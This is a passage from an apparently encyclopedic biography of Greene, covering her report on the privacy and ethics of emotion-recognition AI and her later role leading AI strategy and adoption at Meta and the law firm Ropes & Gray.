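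Greene examines in detail who has access to the result when software infers that someone is depressed. If only the user sees it, it might lead to treatment, or at least give the person a name for the feeling. A more sophisticated system could help the user notice habits that make the depression worse. If an employer sees the result, the user could lose a job. Greene observes that famous athletes and musicians have talked openly about depression, but the risk to other people's reputations and incomes remains. She concludes that as long as it does, detection will often be against a person's interests unless that person controls who sees the result.

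The main medical privacy law in the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), can provide this control only when certain organizations hold the information. It covers health plans, certain health care providers, clearinghouses (which process billing and similar data) and the business associates of all of these. A psychiatrist's record of a depression diagnosis will normally fall under it, but HIPAA would almost certainly not apply if a music service inferred the same depression from the person's listening or a hiring program inferred it from their speech. Most companies exploring emotion detection were outside health care, so the gap covered most of the market.

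This is the most useful part of the report because it shows how to use a question. The same software, with the same accuracy, can go from helpful to harmful when someone else receives its answer. Greene also comes close to recommending that the person have control over the inference and that legal protection extend to companies outside health care.

### Benefits and risks

Greene saw the greatest potential in helping people understand and control their own states. She thought this could reduce loneliness, prevent accidents caused by tiredness and distraction, and save many lives now lost to suicide, homicide and disease. These are hopes for better systems, but she had studies to support some narrower claims. In one, a home robot reduced symptoms of depression in most of a group of older adults who lived alone.

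But automated detection could also reveal feelings that people had chosen to keep private, and do it cheaply and at a distance. Even people whom the software misreads might start hiding their reactions or avoiding certain subjects. The pandemic made this more pressing because work and classes moved to video calls, which employers and schools could record and analyse. Writing as a privacy lawyer, Greene warned Americans not to assume that existing law would forbid all the monitoring they would object to.

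Greene thought automated influence "should be of even more concern" than detection. She argued that because emotion drives action, a system that could influence people's emotions could sway markets and elections or start violence. She cited false news stories, a much cruder tool, which had already provoked mobs to murder.

The argument is plausible, but it shows how much damage emotional manipulation can do more clearly than it shows that AI can manipulate emotions. The social media experiment is more relevant, but the company measured what people wrote, which is no more reliable a sign of their feelings than the cashier's smile. Greene accepted that most products at the time did simpler and less worrying things, such as detecting smiles. One danger with these products was that their makers would claim they did more.

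### What the questions left open

The Hastings Center said Greene's fellowship aimed to develop "ethical guidance" for emotion recognition, and a list of questions is a modest form of guidance. Greene explains that she offered questions because the people she consulted did not agree on the answers, or even on whether these were the right questions.

The disagreement went well beyond her meetings. Ong recalls that at a conference in February 2020, one invited speaker, Henry Kautz, cited affective computing as a threat because governments could use it to find dissidents. A day and a half later another, Stuart Russell, called it crucial to making AI safe, since a machine has to understand human emotions to learn what people value. Ong also found little earlier guidance, as only 11 of 84 statements on AI ethics collected by other researchers mentioned emotion recognition.

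In that setting, a neutral starting point had some value because a company and a civil liberties group could both use it without first conceding the argument. But Greene ruled out nothing, so a company could work through all 39 questions without changing its practices. She asked whether there were applications to avoid completely but did not answer, although AI Now had already called for a ban on emotion recognition in decisions that affect people's lives and access to opportunities.

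Greene went further the next year in a paper with Hernandez and other colleagues. They credit her earlier report with calling for more conversation across fields, but say that emotion AI still needs concrete guidelines, and they offer twelve. Under these guidelines, developers should not treat predictions as the truth about a person's feelings. People should opt in before any measurement begins, and be able to refuse without losing access to important opportunities. They should also be able to delete their data. The paper also turns the point about language into a design rule, under which a system should report "closed eyes" instead of "drowsiness", or a "downturned mouth" instead of a "sad person".

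The rule about refusing is the most demanding, because an applicant who needs a job cannot easily turn down an employer's test. The paper acknowledges that companies were already using the technology in hiring, where equal power "cannot be easily guaranteed". It suggests using the technology to help interviewers conduct better interviews instead of to select candidates. This is firmer than anything in the 2020 report, but it is not a ban. Ong's framework, from the same conference, makes developers responsible for proving that a system works and deploying organisations responsible for how they use it. Ong also leaves open how to weigh an employer's benefit against an applicant's risk.

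Greene later wrote about the kind of meeting on which her report had relied. *AI Governance Multi-Stakeholder Convening* (Greene, 2024) covers structured meetings of companies, researchers, governments and civil society on a shared policy question. It is the fifth of 49 chapters in Oxford University Press's *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2025), in the introductory section. A library citation dates the chapter to 2024, while 31 October 2025 is the publication date of a hardback for the Indian market.

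### Later rules

Some companies withdrew products before the law required it. HireVue, whose analysis of facial expressions in job interviews was one of Greene's examples, announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis. In June 2022 Microsoft said it would retire the feature of its face software that inferred emotional states.

The European Union later answered part of the question Greene had left open. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to guidelines the European Commission published that month, the ban also covers job applicants, and employers cannot use the medical exception to look for burnout or depression among staff. Two uses Greene had listed without judgment, scoring applicants' moods on video and measuring pupils'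 joy in class, are therefore illegal in the EU.

The Act also draws some of the distinctions she wanted. Its preamble separates detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, from using it to infer an emotion. It also does not count tiredness as an emotion, so systems that watch for sleepy drivers remain lawful. But the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as a face, voice or way of typing. Greene's examples included software that searches employees' messages for words associated with depression. The ban does not cover this software because it reads only text, even though an employer could learn much the same thing from it as from a banned system.

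The Act permits most emotion recognition outside work and education but classes it as high-risk. A shop may use AI to infer its customers' moods, for example, but must generally tell them it is doing so.

Blueskeye called the ban in education "a shame", arguing that software able to notice a bored or frustrated pupil could improve teaching safely and ethically. The company sells related technology, so it has an interest in the outcome, but Greene had also taken that benefit seriously. Her depression example suggests a possible compromise in which only the pupil would see the result, though the Act makes no exception for that.

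## AI adoption at Meta and Ropes & Gray

Most of Greene's earlier work on AI was advice, such as suggesting questions for cities to ask before buying sensors and for companies to ask before selling software that reads emotions. At Meta, which owns Facebook, and then at Ropes & Gray, she became responsible for AI adoption, which means getting an organisation's staff to use AI tools in their ordinary work. Unlike an adviser, someone in that role has to persuade busy people to change how they work.

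### Meta

Greene was a senior privacy and public policy manager at Meta and most recently led AI adoption for its policy and legal teams, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Policy Strategist Joins Ropes & Gray as Its First AI Chief* (2025). These may have been two jobs or one that grew, since policy managers mostly deal with laws and regulators rather than with how colleagues adopt AI. Global Legal Post's *Ropes & Gray appoints ex-Meta exec as head of AI strategy* calls her a former Meta "executive", which sounds more senior than the title Bloomberg Law gives.

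It is unclear when she joined Meta or when she took on the adoption work. Meta did not respond when Reuters asked about her departure, according to PYMNTS's *Big Law Expands Artificial Intelligence Roles to Stay Competitive* (2025).

Greene has said little publicly about the job. She was on the AI policy team and did not work directly with outside law firms, but she told Bloomberg Law she had seen how quickly clients need good legal advice. In announcing her new post, Ropes & Gray quoted its chief operating officer, Akhil Sethi, praising her for "driving global AI transformation at Meta" and "delivering measurable results". The announcement includes no measurements and omits which tools the teams used and how many people adopted them, so it is hard to judge how large or successful the work was.

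### The post at Ropes & Gray

Ropes & Gray announced Greene's appointment on 4 December 2025. She works from San Francisco, is one of the firm's top executives, and shares responsibility for AI strategy with the chief information officer, Marsha Stein. Her role covers the firm's business functions as well as its legal practices.

The firm described itself as "among the first AmLaw 25 firms" to create such a post. The American Lawyer magazine's Am Law rankings order US law firms by revenue, and Ropes & Gray took in more than $3.4 billion in 2024. The firm's claim is hard to check without a list of the other firms that created one early.

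Ropes & Gray's profile of Greene gives her title as "Chief of Artificial Intelligence Strategy" in the heading, as in the announcement, and "Chief of Artificial Intelligence" in the text, which is probably a shortening. The profile still listed her in June 2026. In late November, *Artificial Intelligence*, the firm's overview of its AI work, included a chief of AI strategy among the leaders of its innovation team but did not name the person. Greene therefore probably still holds the post in December 2026.

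Other large firms had created similar posts earlier. Asian Legal Business' *ALB OCTOBER 2024 (ASIA EDITION)* carried a Reuters report that Akin and McDermott Will & Emery had hired people to lead their AI work. In 2025, according to PYMNTS, Husch Blackwell recruited from Adobe, Fisher Phillips from Walmart, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer appointed a global chief AI officer. The trend continued in 2026, when Arnold & Porter promoted Roger Maeda, who had directed its IT applications, and Pinsent Masons chose a specialist in knowledge management. Global Legal Post's *Arnold & Porter appoints first chief artificial intelligence officer*, which reports Maeda's promotion, cites Greene's hiring as an example of the trend. There is not yet a standard background for the job, and Greene's mix of law, policy and engineering is unusual even in this group.

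### Her views on AI in law firms

Greene, then a new executive at the firm, told Bloomberg Law she was glad that people there had not waited for "a central position and vision" before trying AI. This makes practical sense, because lawyers know which of their own tasks are slow, and a central office can later spread the methods that work. The firm's director of legal knowledge management, Patrick Ryan, made a similar observation about a competition in 2026. In an article that Ropes & Gray (2026) summarised, he said that the teams worked on processes they were already involved in and that none tried to build "a giant bot that solves every problem".

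She expected AI to affect training, recruiting and finance as well as client work. She also claimed that outside counsel, the law firms a company hires, can see what many clients are doing with AI, so they can collect good practices and share them with those clients.

This is plausible, because a company's own lawyers mostly see their own company. But a law firm must keep each client's information confidential, so it can share only general lessons, and competing clients may be wary even of those. The argument also suits the firm's commercial interests. Its chair, Julie Jones, made much the same argument two months earlier in Bloomberg Law's *Best Lawyers, Best AI* (2025), saying that in-house departments cannot match what law firms see across competitors.

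Clients may want this kind of knowledge. Colleen Nihill, chief AI and knowledge officer at another large US firm, said in Morgan Lewis' *How Will Mass Gen AI Adoption Change Law Firms?* (2026) that more clients were asking for examples of how firms used their AI tools.

### Paid time to learn

The firm's best-known AI scheme, TrAIlblazers, began as a pilot in November 2025, the month before Greene's appointment. Large law firms set associates a yearly target of billable hours, which are normally hours they can charge to clients, so time spent learning a new tool usually puts them behind. TrAIlblazers lets first-year associates count AI training, simulations and experiments towards the target.

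Legal Cheek's *Ropes & Gray encourages junior lawyers to spend 20% of billable time* (2025) reports that first-years could spend about a fifth of their 1,900 hours learning AI, or roughly 400 hours (an exact fifth is 380). According to LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026), the firm does not charge clients for this time, so it bears the cost.

After Greene arrived, the firm extended the scheme to trainees and newly qualified lawyers in Europe. City AM's *Ropes & Gray offers junior lawyers 20 per cent billable credit* describes formal training, mentoring circles led by partners, and groups of junior lawyers working on real client problems. In summer 2026 the firm held the TrAIlblazer Cup, in which 25 teams of first-year and summer associates from its seven US offices built AI tools for legal work. The firm planned to use the resulting ideas more widely.

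A later scheme, AI Ascend, also covers more senior lawyers and lets participants credit up to 100 "Innovation Hours" a year, whether or not the work relates to a client's case. Robert (2026) reports in *Latham & Watkins devotes $1M to AI program for associates* that more than 1,000 associates and counsel (experienced lawyers who are not partners) can use it. If 1,000 of them used every hour, the firm would credit 100,000 hours a year, equal to the full annual targets of about 53 first-year associates. The hours help lawyers meet the firm's requirement that all lawyers and business support staff use AI in their daily work.

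Rival firms are spending on AI differently. Robert reports that Latham & Watkins set aside $1 million to reward associates who contribute to AI projects in 2027, and that Kirkland & Ellis reportedly plans to spend $500 million over several years on its own AI platform.

### The due diligence tool

In September 2026 Ropes & Gray announced that it was developing a tool with OpenAI for due diligence, the review of a company's contracts, liabilities and legal disputes before a deal. Teams of lawyers read through the company's documents in a "data room", which is usually online, to look for problems. One common problem is a change-of-control clause, which may let an important customer cancel a contract if the company gets a new owner.

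*Ropes & Gray develops OpenAI tool for deal diligence* (Sugue, 2026) describes a tool, still in development, that is meant to follow the steps the firm's lawyers take, identify risks, flag exceptions and raise the most serious issues early. It is meant to produce a report organised by issue in hours, rather than the several days manual review takes, and lawyers will still oversee the output. The firm gave no financial terms or timetable for using the tool, so LawFuel's description of the project as a "joint venture" may overstate the arrangement.

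Before Ropes & Gray, Willkie (2026) announced a similar collaboration with OpenAI on the firm's own tools. The 22 July announcement also included ChatGPT Enterprise for the whole firm.

### Greene's part in the work

Much of this activity had started without her. By October 2025 the firm was already using the legal AI products Harvey and Hebbia, testing "hundreds" of others, and sending technology staff to client pitch meetings. It had also given that year's summer associates hands-on experience with generative AI, according to Law360's *For Summer Associate AI, Ropes & Gray Rethinks The Cloud*.

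The firm credits its custom AI tools to a team, and its overview lists the chief information officer, the chief of AI strategy, the practice innovation counsel and the director of technology innovation as the team's four leaders. The OpenAI project seems to fall within the team's remit, but Sugue's article quotes Jones and does not mention Greene. Others also spoke publicly for the training schemes. Jane Rogers, a member of the firm's management committee, commented on the European expansion, and Ropes & Gray's account of the TrAIlblazer Cup quotes a partner, the chief legal talent officer and Ryan.

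AI Ascend is the most likely place to find Greene's influence, since it closely matches her responsibilities and appears to have begun after she arrived, but the firm's overview does not credit her with designing it. Her absence from the coverage doesn't show that she did little, because law firms have good reasons to put partners forward in the press. Still, one can confidently attribute to her only her views and a share in leading the innovation team so far.

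### Evidence of results

The firm's published evidence consists mainly of anecdotes. For example, before Greene arrived, partner Jackie Cohen asked associates to draft an unusual cryptocurrency agreement from a term sheet and a contract from another area of law. She told Bloomberg Law that the first draft took about 20 minutes with AI, rather than the four or five hours she would have expected. The lawyers then changed it "monumentally" before sending it out. Her figures cover only the first draft, not the whole job.

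In the practice that advises registered funds, two first-years report to partners each month on how they have used AI. One of their examples was a quick analysis of an unfamiliar type of agreement against public filings with the US securities regulator. Elizabeth Reza, a partner, said it was exciting to see a first-year "seniorized" so quickly. Her comment suggests that AI can help a beginner with unfamiliar work, but it is one partner's impression.

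The firm may have better evidence internally. JD Journal (2025) reported that the firm planned to collect data on how associates used their AI hours, the quality of what they produced and how engaged they were. The firm's later public accounts of the scheme do not include this data.

Research by BARBRI Professional Education, reported in LawFuel's *Law Firms Are Rolling Out AI Faster Than They Can Measure Changes* (2026), found that nearly every law firm had made progress in introducing AI tools, but that support for training, adoption and measurable returns had lagged. BARBRI provides legal training, so it has an interest in that conclusion. LawFuel also reports that 70 percent of in-house lawyers expect their outside firms to become more productive with AI, but only 6 percent think most of their firms deliver.

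Ropes & Gray promises to discuss AI use with clients before each phase of a matter and to give them "self-scoring methods" for seeing how it was used. That could help close the gap if clients find the scores credible.

### Criticism and replies

In a quick BTI Consulting survey of associates across firms, 63.5 percent approved of the 400-hour scheme and 4.9 percent thought it terrible. But the approving group included 23.2 percent who worried that time spent on AI would make it harder to finish their other work. Reza's answer is that full credit puts AI "on the same page" as everything else associates do. Although the credit protects their yearly totals, associates still have to meet the same client deadlines.

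BTI also called the scheme "as much of a market positioning move as an innovation move". It is probably both. Karabin (2025), in *Two Big Law firms unveil AI-specific training for first-year associates*, cites the lawyer Stephen Embry's view that such schemes give up short-term revenue to prepare lawyers for later. This counts against the charge that the scheme is mere publicity, because a firm that only wanted attention could get it for less money.

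A more serious worry is that AI will do the tasks that teach junior lawyers their trade. Amy Ross, the firm's chief legal talent officer, said in an article summarised by Ropes & Gray (2025) that the firm would keep hiring and training new lawyers, but that first-year work "will evolve". In line with this, the firm is increasing its intake of trainees, according to Taddia (2026) in *Ropes & Gray Bets AI Will Fuel More Work*, but it is still uncertain whether there will be work for them.

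The bet depends on how law firms make money. Suppose AI cuts a review from 100 billable hours to 40. A firm charging by the hour would need two and a half times as many reviews to bill the same total. Jones expects lower costs to bring in that extra work, including mid-sized deals that the firm had lost on price. He thinks AI could shrink clients' legal departments more than their use of outside firms. AT&T, by contrast, has shifted thousands of hours of law firm work to an in-house AI unit and plans to cut its national list of firms from about 30 to between 18 and 20, according to LawFuel. AT&T is only one company, but its example suggests that law firms may not keep all the gains from efficiency.

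It is also debatable whether a firm needs an AI chief, since Ropes & Gray had made considerable progress without one. MLex's *Law Firms Expand AI Roles Beyond C-Suite To Lawyer Ranks* describes firms adding AI specialists to their practising lawyers, at partner and associate level, and quotes Adam Unikowsky of Jenner & Block, who wants his firm to have "the best lawyers at using AI". On the need for a chief, Greene answered that the early experiments had given a central strategy something to build on. Ryan O'Leary, a legal technology analyst at IDC, told Global Legal Post that such appointments would become more common, and that firms still had to work out how AI fits with the billable hour. Someone has to decide that for the whole firm, but it is not clear how much of the decision belongs to Greene at Ropes & Gray.
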